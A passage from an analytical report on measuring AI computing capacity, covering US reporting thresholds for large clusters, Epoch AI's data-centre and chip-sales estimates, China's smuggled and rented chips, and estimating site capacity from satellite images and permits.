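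By June 2024, at least one site, QTS Richmond 1 in Virginia, was above the threshold at 8 bits, with 67,700 H100e in two converted buildings. By the time BIS published its draft rule in September, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 100,600 H100e, and Colossus 1 in Memphis had 100,000. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI. These were the largest known sites in the country, and both were above the threshold at 8 bits but about 1% short of it at 16 bits. BIS had not specified the precision, so it was unclear whether the rule would cover any known site.

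When Trump revoked the order, eight sites had passed the threshold at 8 bits, but only one, a site in Hillsboro, Oregon, that probably belongs to Meta, had passed it at 16 bits. The 8-bit count then rose from eight to 54 in less than 20 months, doubling about every seven months.

The 16-bit columns are calculated by halving every chip's 8-bit speed, but not all chips slow down by exactly half. Some older TPUs slow down less, so Papillion may really have been above the threshold at both precisions. Rubin chips slow down more. A site in Narvik, Norway, that Microsoft will probably use is due to open with 30,000 Rubins at the end of 2026. Its 265,000 H100e would be more than five times the threshold at 8 bits but only 1.2 times the threshold at 16 bits.

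### Errors, revisions and missing sites

For an ordinary site, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to lie within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate 80% of the time. An error of that size matters little for sites far above the threshold, but it could put five of the 54 sites below 50,500 H100e and four others, now just under that line, above it. If all the errors went the same way, the 8-bit count for September 2026 would be as low as 49 or as high as 58. The 16-bit count is much less certain, ranging from 30 to 50, because many recent sites hold around 100,000 H100e, which is close to the 16-bit threshold.

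Missing sites are a bigger problem than errors in size. The June 2026 version of the records lists 34 sites above the 8-bit threshold on 11 June. The September version lists 47 for the same day, because Epoch AI had added sites, including the ones in Richmond and Hillsboro, and raised its estimates for most of Google's. It also lowered at least one estimate, cutting Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, China, from about 130,000 H100e to 32,000. The September version lists that site's hardware as 213,000 H20s, a slow chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Someone who compared the June count with the September count would see 20 new sites in three months, but only about seven of them opened in that time.

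Epoch AI estimated that its June data covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100e out of 20.2 million. By September the share had reached 44%, with 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers* page. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so most of the missing capacity is presumably in smaller ones, but some of these could still exceed 50,500 H100e. If a third of the 15 million H100e missing in March were in sites of 75,000 each, the count of sites above the threshold would have been short by about 67, which is more than the total counted above it in September.

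The comparison between countries is less reliable than the total because Epoch AI prioritises the United States. Only five of the 54 sites are outside it, one each in Norway, Indonesia, China, Britain and Malaysia. The Chinese site is Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with 117,000 H100e in the September records. In November Epoch AI put it at 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second and larger site. If Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e, Horinger would have about 78,000, which would still pass the threshold at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit.

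A site also differs from a cluster as the order defined it. The order and the draft rule both required fast links, whereas Epoch AI says the buildings it groups into one data centre "may or may not be networked together". It groups buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and are near each other, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart. The Hillsboro site has four buildings with about 31,000 H100e each, so without a fast network between them it contains no reportable cluster at either precision. This difference matters less as each building holds more computing capacity. Google's site in Arcola, Virginia, reaches 108,000 H100e in a single building.

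### Why BIS counted so few companies

BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its limits for models and clusters. The three sites above the 8-bit threshold that month belonged to at most three companies: Google, SpaceXAI and the owner of the chips in Richmond, whom the records don't identify. No sites were above the 16-bit threshold, which might explain the lower bound of zero. But BIS didn't say which precision it meant, so the match may be a coincidence.

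The number of companies could exceed the number of working clusters because the estimate included developers of large models, who might rent their hardware. The proposed rule in the Federal Register also covered plans for the six months after each quarter. Nine more sites crossed the 8-bit threshold between the rule's publication and the end of March 2025. If their owners had known the schedules in advance, companies could have reported 12 sites to BIS that autumn instead of three. The 12 sites had at most seven owners.

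Since then the number of facilities has grown much faster than the number of companies that own them. Of the 54 sites in the September 2026 count, Google owns 17 and Meta 13, which together is more than half. Microsoft has five. Amazon and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, have four each, and Oracle and SpaceXAI have two each. Nebius, Huawei and Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, have one each. The owners of the remaining four are unknown. There are therefore between ten and 14 owners, so BIS's upper limit of 15 would still have held for cluster owners two years later, even though the number of sites had grown eighteenfold.

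The maximum number of reporting companies depends on who counts as possessing a cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic own none of these sites, but they are the main or only users of several of the largest. If tenants also had to report, those two alone would raise the maximum to 16. A short list of companies means less work for BIS, but its length doesn't measure the national compute stock. Meta's thirteenth site added as much capacity as a new company's first site of the same size would have, but it didn't change the number of companies.

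### The largest site

The table shows the largest single site over time. The rows up to May 2026 are from Epoch AI's June 2026 series, and the last two are from its website in late November. Each multiple is the site's computing capacity divided by 10^20 OP/s.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100e | Multiple at 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
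| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
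| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| 27 November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| 30 November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 29.2 | 14.6 |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the records up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors and repeated the fit 1,000 times, 90% of the results fell between 2.3 times a year (a doubling every ten months) and 5.1 times a year (a doubling every five months).

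The curve has fit the data so far. It starts at 93,000 H100e in August 2024 and, growing 3.3 times a year, reaches about 1.46 million at the end of November 2026, almost exactly the latest figure for Colossus 2. The match is partly due to timing, because the figure from three days earlier was 24% below the curve. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July and no site to go much beyond that until the second half of 2027. The next records on its list were a Google site called Goodnight, at 2 million in October 2027; QTS Cedar Rapids, at 3.5 million in November 2027; and Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million, or 73 times the 8-bit threshold, in January 2028. Epoch AI considers delays to such projects more likely than early completion.

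The dates in the table are best read as approximate. The last two rows are three days apart, and SpaceXAI can hardly have installed 363,000 H100e in that time. More likely, Epoch AI updated its estimate in one step, from 946 MW of IT power to 1,246 MW. The increase of 363,000 H100e is alone seven times the order's threshold. Prometheus's listing changed even more oddly. It held the record in June with 760,000 H100e, was missing from the top five on 27 November even though the fifth-largest facility had 637,000, and was back three days later with 770,000.

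The September records would also change the start of the series, because they list Papillion at 100,600 H100e. Colossus 1, at 100,000, would therefore not have taken the lead in September 2024. Hillsboro would have led from that November with 124,000, then QTS Richmond 1 for two weeks in February 2025 with 126,000, before Colossus 1 doubled in size. Nobody outside these companies could have ranked the facilities this way at the time. With quarterly reports, BIS could have done so within months, but only for owners who interpreted the precision in the same way.

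Estimates of the largest installations depend heavily on the source. An April 2025 list of AI supercomputers, based largely on public announcements, ranked a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s as the world's largest in June 2024. The later site records give QTS Richmond 1 nearly three times that capacity in the same month. They show Papillion with more than three times the Meta cluster's capacity by August, or four times on the revised figure. Part of the difference arises because a site can contain several clusters. But a list based on announcements will also tend to miss sites whose owners never disclose their chip counts.

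The compilers found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. Starting from Meta's cluster, the supposed leader in June 2024, that rate gives only 156,000 H100e for June 2026. Starting from Colossus 1, whose size was public, with 200,000 in March 2025, it gives 635,000. The actual leader at the beginning of June 2026 was Prometheus, with 760,000, so the first forecast was almost five times too low and the second was 16% too low. The growth rate was a little slow, but the choice of starting point caused a much larger error.

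### Keeping a threshold useful

The order had no formula for updating the threshold, so BIS could have left it unchanged, doubled it on a schedule or tied it to the largest cluster. The table applies each option from 30 October 2023 onward, at 8-bit precision. The last column gives the share of all working capacity in the site records that would fall under the reporting duty. It uses 1,112,000 H100e for Colossus 2 and 818,000 for New Carlisle, about what Epoch AI expected them to reach by July 2026.

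| Design | Threshold in October 2023 (H100e) | Threshold on 4 September 2026 (H100e) | Sites captured on 4 September 2026 | Share of recorded capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^20 OP/s | 50,500 | 50,500 | 54 | 98% |
| Doubling every 12 months | 50,500 | 202,000 | 21 | about 65% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 50,500 | 808,000 | 2 | about 16% |
| A quarter of the largest site | 10,100 | 278,000 | 8 or 9 | about 42% |

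The shares are shares of the recorded sites only, which lean towards the largest. Against a full national stock they would all be lower.

A fixed threshold captures more facilities every year, which is useful for measuring a compute stock. The objection is that it eventually reaches facilities nobody had in mind in 2023. With H100s, as in Hillsboro, 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits takes about 73 MW of IT power. A CoreWeave building in Norway reaches it with 42 MW of Blackwell chips, and the Rubin chips planned for Narvik would need less than 18 MW. If that continues, the reporting duty will reach ordinary commercial data centres with a rack or two of the newest chips in every row, and the list of reporting companies will grow. This hadn't happened on any scale by September 2026. The 54 sites had at most 14 owners, so the paperwork was still small and BIS would have had little reason to raise the threshold.

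Doubling on a schedule gives companies certainty, because they can calculate the threshold years ahead. After n completed intervals it is

T = 50,500 × 2ⁿ H100e

and everything depends on the length of the interval. A yearly doubling lags behind construction and keeps a useful number of sites in view, but it moves in jumps. Under the third doubling, on 30 October 2026, the threshold would have gone from 202,000 to 404,000 H100e. At least seven sites would have stayed above it, and most of the other 14 would probably have dropped out overnight with all their chips still running.

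A threshold that doubled every seven months, matching the growth of the largest site, would have ended up capturing no facilities. The fifth doubling, on 30 September 2026, would bring it to 1.6 million H100e, above even the latest figure for Colossus 2. The order's threshold was already higher than any known site in 2023, and the largest site cannot gain much on a threshold that grows at the same rate. A regulator using this design would have to set the initial threshold well below the size of the largest cluster.

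Setting the threshold as a share of the largest cluster avoids that problem. The largest cluster's operator always has to report, and the number of reporting sites stays fairly stable. A threshold set at a quarter of the largest known site would have captured at least four sites in October 2023 and eight or nine in September 2026. One set at a tenth would have captured about 38 in September 2026. A relative threshold suits an official who wants to know which companies are close to the frontier.

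Setting the limit at a quarter of the largest cluster also makes one company's legal duty depend on what its rivals build. When the estimate for Colossus 2 rose in November 2026, the limit would have risen from 278,000 to 369,000 H100e. Google's site in Mesa, Arizona, at 290,000, would no longer have had to report, although nothing there had changed. BIS would have to know the size of the largest cluster before it could set the limit, and publishing the limit would reveal that size, because anyone could multiply it by four. That is hard to reconcile with the confidentiality the Defense Production Act promises companies.

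A fixed threshold works best for estimating a national total, and its advantage would grow over time because the other designs exempt machines that are still installed. BIS could combine two of the options by asking every owner above 10^20 OP/s only for chip counts and addresses, and keeping the detailed questions about security and model development for sites with more than a quarter of the largest site's capacity. Companies could fill in the short form from their own inventories, and a site that dropped below the higher threshold would still be counted.

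## Estimates from company announcements and chip sales

Companies can choose whether to announce a cluster, but listed chip-makers have to report their revenue to investors. An announcement may include a cluster's location and number of chips. Revenue figures don't include these details, but they cover nearly every chip a maker sells, including those in unannounced clusters.

### A list of announced clusters

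*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 clusters that started up between 2019 and early 2025. This is the April 2025 list that ranked a Meta cluster first in the world for June 2024. A system qualified if it had AI chips on a single campus and, when it first ran, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 H100e, a twenty-fifth of the order's threshold. Older systems stayed on the list as the leaders grew, whereas under a rising reporting threshold they would drop out.

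Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 Cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched country by country. The searches found more than 20,000 websites. A language model extracted about 2,500 possible systems from them, which people then checked. The team added systems from other sources, including the Top500, a voluntary ranking of mostly scientific supercomputers. Two Chinese-language analysts looked for systems in China. The team keeps the details of that search private because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had later lost their content or carried malware.

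The full file has 825 entries, including some from before 2019. Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that fell outside their definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be on a single campus, 15 that were too uncertain and 113 that were only planned. They calculated country totals from the remaining 470. This filtering suits a ranking of individual systems, but it lowers national totals, because a cluster spread over several Chinese campuses is still part of China's stock. For example, the filter removed 30,000 H20s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owns, because they might not all be on one campus.

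In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance on the list and China about 15%. The United States had 850,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000.

The percentages imply that the United States had five times China's capacity, whereas the H100e figures imply nearly eight times. The percentages use 16-bit speeds. For the H100e figures, Pilz and colleagues divided each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits, by the H100's 8-bit speed. Many of the Chinese entries probably have only a 16-bit speed, so this conversion would count them at about half of what a 16-bit comparison would. China's share of the same list is at most 11% when measured in H100e.

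### What companies left unannounced

Pilz and colleagues then measured how much their list missed by comparing it with published estimates of each company's Nvidia chips, mostly H100s, at the end of 2024. The comparison gives a rare estimate of how much companies disclose voluntarily.

| Company | Estimated chips | Chips on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
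| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google (2024 purchases) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon's AWS (2024 purchases) | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Tencent (2024 purchases) | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Pilz and colleagues estimate coverage at 20% for Microsoft and 10% for AWS. The AWS figure may depend on clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 without saying whether they were on one campus. 20,000 H100s would be a tenth of AWS's estimated total, so including them would raise its coverage from zero to 10%.

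The list's coverage also varies by chip. It included an estimated 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s and 18% of AMD's MI300s, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and none of roughly one million H20s. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers, so they have a reason to publicise successful projects. Google used its TPUs in its own data centres and gained little from announcing more than a few large clusters. Chinese owners have had a reason not to announce their systems, because announcements of Chinese supercomputers around 2020 often led to US sanctions. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022.

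Even the systems behind well-known models were hard to identify. Pilz and colleagues found a plausible system for about half of the 25 largest known training runs and official confirmation for only a third.

They concluded that the list covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If coverage were the same everywhere, the true totals would be five to ten times those listed, or 4.3 to 8.5 million H100e in the United States and 0.6 to 1.1 million in China. These ranges are too wide to track a national stock from year to year.

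The country shares could still be about right if the list missed a similar fraction of every country's stock. Pilz and colleagues checked this for China by comparing their 16-bit total with one from the market research firm IDC. Their list covered 10–20% of IDC's total in each year from 2020 to 2024, similar to the coverage they estimated for the United States. They found no reliable total for any other country.

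With coverage this low, one entry can noticeably change a country's share. Colossus alone accounted for almost a quarter of the US total. China's share on the list reached about 40% in early 2022 before falling again, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether its actual share did the same. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds when they used Epoch AI's cluster data. The US figures should also be treated as lower bounds, since the list had none of Apple's H100s and hardly any of Google's.

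Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report both their largest systems and their total infrastructure. Reporting total infrastructure would go further than the 2023 order, which covered only clusters above the threshold.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI takes the opposite approach and starts with the money that chip-makers earn. Its calculation for Nvidia has four steps. It begins with reported revenue. Nvidia earned $115.3 billion from data centres in the financial year that ended in January 2025, of which $102.3 billion was for computing hardware, according to the figures Epoch AI collected. Nvidia doesn't consistently break this down by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the mix from the company's comments on its earnings. It divides the revenue for each model by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, then converts the chips into H100e by their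 8-bit speed. For each model,

H100e = (revenue × model's share ÷ price) × (chip's speed ÷ H100's speed)

and adding up the models gives the total capacity sold.

Suppose Nvidia earned $30 billion in a quarter, half from H100s at $25,000 each and half from Blackwell chips at $40,000. It would have sold 600,000 H100s and 375,000 Blackwells. A Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so the total would be 1.54 million H100 equivalents. If Blackwells really cost $30,000, Nvidia would have sold 500,000 of them, and the total would be 1.85 million, a fifth higher. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not its wholesale prices, so much of the error comes from the assumed prices and mix of chips.

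Google records no sales for the TPUs it uses itself, but estimates can use the revenue that its supplier Broadcom reports from them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. Epoch AI believes these five companies' chips account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total, more than 15 million H100e worldwide. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's figure for 31 March was 20.2 million, and it measured the coverage of its site records against that total.

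The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales, measured by computing power, have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the whole stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Extrapolating from March at these rates gives a stock of about 32 or 37 million H100e at the end of September 2026. Actual deliveries were certainly large, since Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equal to two million H100e and twice the computing power it shipped in the second quarter.

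The sales total is also a check on the list of announced clusters. Dividing the March 2026 total by 3.3, the annual growth factor, gives about six million H100e for March 2025. The American, Chinese and European systems on the list came to about one million, or 17% of that, which is within the range that Pilz and colleagues had estimated by other means.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia rarely discloses each buyer's share of its sales. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using estimates from financial analysts and market researchers. For 2024, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google.

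Epoch AI then checks the shares against the companies' investment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's investment than in 2024, even though AI was presumably driving that investment up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also adjusts the shares to match Nvidia's own statements. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia put its top five customers at "a little over 50%", so Epoch AI reduced every company's share to bring the total to 53%.

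These adjustments are reasonable but leave room for large errors. In January 2024, Meta announced that it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000, and Meta never confirmed whether it met its plan. The difference of 116,000 chips is more than twice the order's threshold. To account for such uncertainty, Epoch AI runs its model many times with different inputs and publishes the median and a 90% range.

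Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, largely because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around five million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Announcements had revealed under 4% of Google's TPUs, so an estimate based on announcements alone would have badly understated its holdings.

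All five companies are American, but the 71% figure understates the share of the world's compute stock that American companies own, because it omits others such as CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. It doesn't measure the share located in the US, because the five companies also build data centres abroad.

Epoch AI's sales and site estimates also share some data. Epoch bases its sales estimate for SpaceXAI on the data-centre capacity in its site records, so agreement between the two estimates for that company doesn't confirm either one.

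### Who uses them

A chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's in these figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Capacity used, median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
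| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or at most two-fifths of the 15 million or more that Epoch AI had counted worldwide by January. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Google DeepMind appears to use about a third of the chips its parent company owns, but the range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and products such as search.

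The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. To convert that power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips match the mix Nvidia sold several months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an example in which Nvidia sells a million H100s, which need 1,500 watts each once installed, and a million A100s, which need 1,000. An extra 100 MW would then be 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s, or 40,000 of each. The method would underestimate OpenAI's computing if OpenAI received the newest chips earlier than other customers, because the same power would then support more computing.

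### Which country the chips went to

Sales figures do not show where chips end up, and Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not cover location. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate location separately. It found that 72% of new AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

The method relies on a manufacturing bottleneck. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so trade records can help trace where the chips go from there. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's results, puts the US share at 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

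The 72% total does not confirm the 75% that Pilz and colleagues found, because the two figures cover different periods. Their list ended in March 2025. Most of the chips that had arrived by then came in years when the US share was 60–63%, so the list probably overstated the US share by ten points or more. This may be partly because it missed clusters in smaller markets. Countries other than the United States and China had only about 10% of the capacity on the list, compared with 18% in the customs estimate.

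If 72% of the 20.2 million H100e sold by March 2026 were in the United States, the US stock would be about 14.5 million H100e. Because this estimate uses customs data, it is a better guide to location than one based on company headquarters. But Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers, so a chip may cross several borders before anyone installs it. A customs record shows that a shipment entered a country, but the servers may later leave or sit in a warehouse.

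### Sold but not yet running

Chip-makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre with enough power and cooling, and installation can take further weeks or months. Until installation is finished, the chips count as sold but can't be used.

This delay matters because the stock is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a quarter of all the chips ever sold were sold in the last three months. If chips take three months on average to start running, about 15 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by March 2026 were in operation. If they take six months, the figure is 11 million. A power shortage would lengthen the delay, but this would not show up in sales figures. Epoch AI's site records left out about 15 million H100e in March 2026, but some of that capacity may not have been running yet.

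Retired chips cause a smaller error in the same direction, because cumulative sales still include chips that owners have scrapped. If every chip stopped working after three years, only 3% of the cumulative total would be gone at the faster of the two growth rates and 6% at the slower one. Those percentages would rise quickly if sales levelled off.

Epoch AI's headline figures leave out finished chips that Nvidia and other makers have not yet sold. This is correct for a count of working capacity, but those chips could be in use a few months later.

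### China's smuggled and rented chips

China's compute stock is harder to measure because some of its chips arrive illegally and some of the chips its companies use are in other countries. Epoch AI estimates the legal supply from sales of chips designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20, and attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. Using estimates from Epoch AI and others, the New York Times put Chinese companies' holdings at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* reproduces the figures.

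Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its ownership estimates but separately estimates how many chips and servers smugglers physically moved into China. Its evidence on diverted chips comes mainly from public indictments and journalism. A count of known cases could be too low, because prosecutors and journalists presumably don't discover every shipment, or too high, because some of the alleged shipments may not have reached China.

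The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers large-scale smuggling likely. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* warns that detailed data is hard to collect under existing laws. Epoch AI's overall estimate is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, but each median falls well within the others' ranges. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024.

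Trade statistics give some independent support. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips. The difference does not prove smuggling, since customs agencies can classify goods or assign countries of origin differently, and the comparison covers only one possible smuggling route.

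In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that about a fifth of the computing power available to China came from rented machines overseas. If so, counting by user instead of location would make China's stock 25% larger. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third, which would have made the stock over 50% larger. ChinaTalk changed its estimate after building a new model of Chinese compute, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies rented less.

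ChinaTalk has also tried to check the total in two ways. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip China has obtained by any route, and a companion article works out how much computing Chinese developers would need to train and run their models. The second approach could reveal chips missing from sales or customs records, but it depends on how efficiently developers use their hardware, which they seldom disclose.

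China's share of the world stock also depends on the unit. According to the customs estimate, China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips since 2022 but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. The 10% figure may understate China's share of the capacity to run finished models. Pilz and colleagues point out that the H20 has only a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but performs about as well on some of this work, because it reads data from memory quickly. H100e measures only arithmetic, so a Chinese data centre full of H20s could serve more users than its H100e figure suggests.

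## Estimates from satellite images and building permits

Satellite images can help show which building chips went to and whether they have been switched on, while sales and customs records can only place them in a country. An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is large, usually stands outdoors and comes in a few standard types. An analyst can count that equipment in the images, estimate how much power the computers inside draw, and work out how many chips that power could run. The estimate comes with an address and an approximate start date, so it can be used directly in a count of compute by location without sending owners a questionnaire.

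### Finding a site and reading the image

The search for a data centre usually starts with written sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county on Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts also find some sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centres while tracing Meta's nearby Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

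The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a data centre from above. The hall that holds the chips is normally the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look much the same, so the surroundings matter more than the building. A building with only lorries and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse. Backup generators are slim boxes in rows, without fans. Cooling towers are rectangular blocks topped with a few large round fans, while air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many small fans. A substation in the United States is an open grey lot full of transformers and steel frames, but in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors.

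Identifying these features requires images with pixels no more than 50 cm wide, and counting the fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 cm or less. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, which is enough to see land clearing and new buildings. Analysts can therefore use the free images to follow construction and buy a few sharper ones, at hundreds to thousands of dollars each, to count equipment.

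The Federation tested announcements by Khazna, an Emirati developer, in this way. In October 2024 Khazna said that a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the Emirates, would be running by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but in the same April statement it postponed the end of the first phase to December 2026. Anyone who relied on the first announcement would have added 100 MW to the Emirati total more than a year too early.

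Permits give details that images can't show. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak power, although Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than that. A permit also records only what the owner is allowed to build, which can differ from what is on the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. The company dismantled the extra turbines after residents complained, and an image from that October shows 12.

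### Google Omaha, from fans to chips

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has three working buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that they have 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100s, about four times the order's threshold when measured at 8-bit precision.

Epoch AI first works out when each building started operating. Google began clearing the land in November 2021. Epoch AI judged Building 1 to be working by April 2024, six months after its roof was complete, and Building 2 by November 2024, eight months after its roof was complete. In October 2025 Building 3 had fans on two of its cooling towers. It looked almost finished in mid-May 2026, the date of the latest sharp image, so Epoch AI assumed that it opened at the end of June.

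Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using each unit's type, floor area, and number and diameter of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total of 210.5 MW. A permit allows an unusually good check because it lists how much water the towers can handle, which is 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's convention, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the towers can remove 211.7 MW.

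Epoch AI then converts cooling into the power of the computers:

IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, besides the IT equipment. It lies between 1 and the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI sets this ratio at 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information. A Google building with 210.5 MW of cooling should therefore have between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

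Yet the Omaha record lists only 79 MW for each building. Google may have installed much more cooling than its computers need, as a reserve or for hot days, or Epoch AI may have based the lower figure on other evidence. At 175 MW a building, the site would have about 440,000 H100e instead of 199,000, so even an almost perfect estimate of the towers' cooling capacity leaves room for a large error about the computers' capacity.

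The last step, from power to chips, uses no image at all. Where the owner hasn't disclosed its hardware, Epoch AI looks up which chips that company was buying one quarter before the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. For a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. The number of chips follows from the power each one needs:

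chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server, the network and other IT equipment. Epoch AI took it from an Nvidia design and applies it to other makers' servers too.

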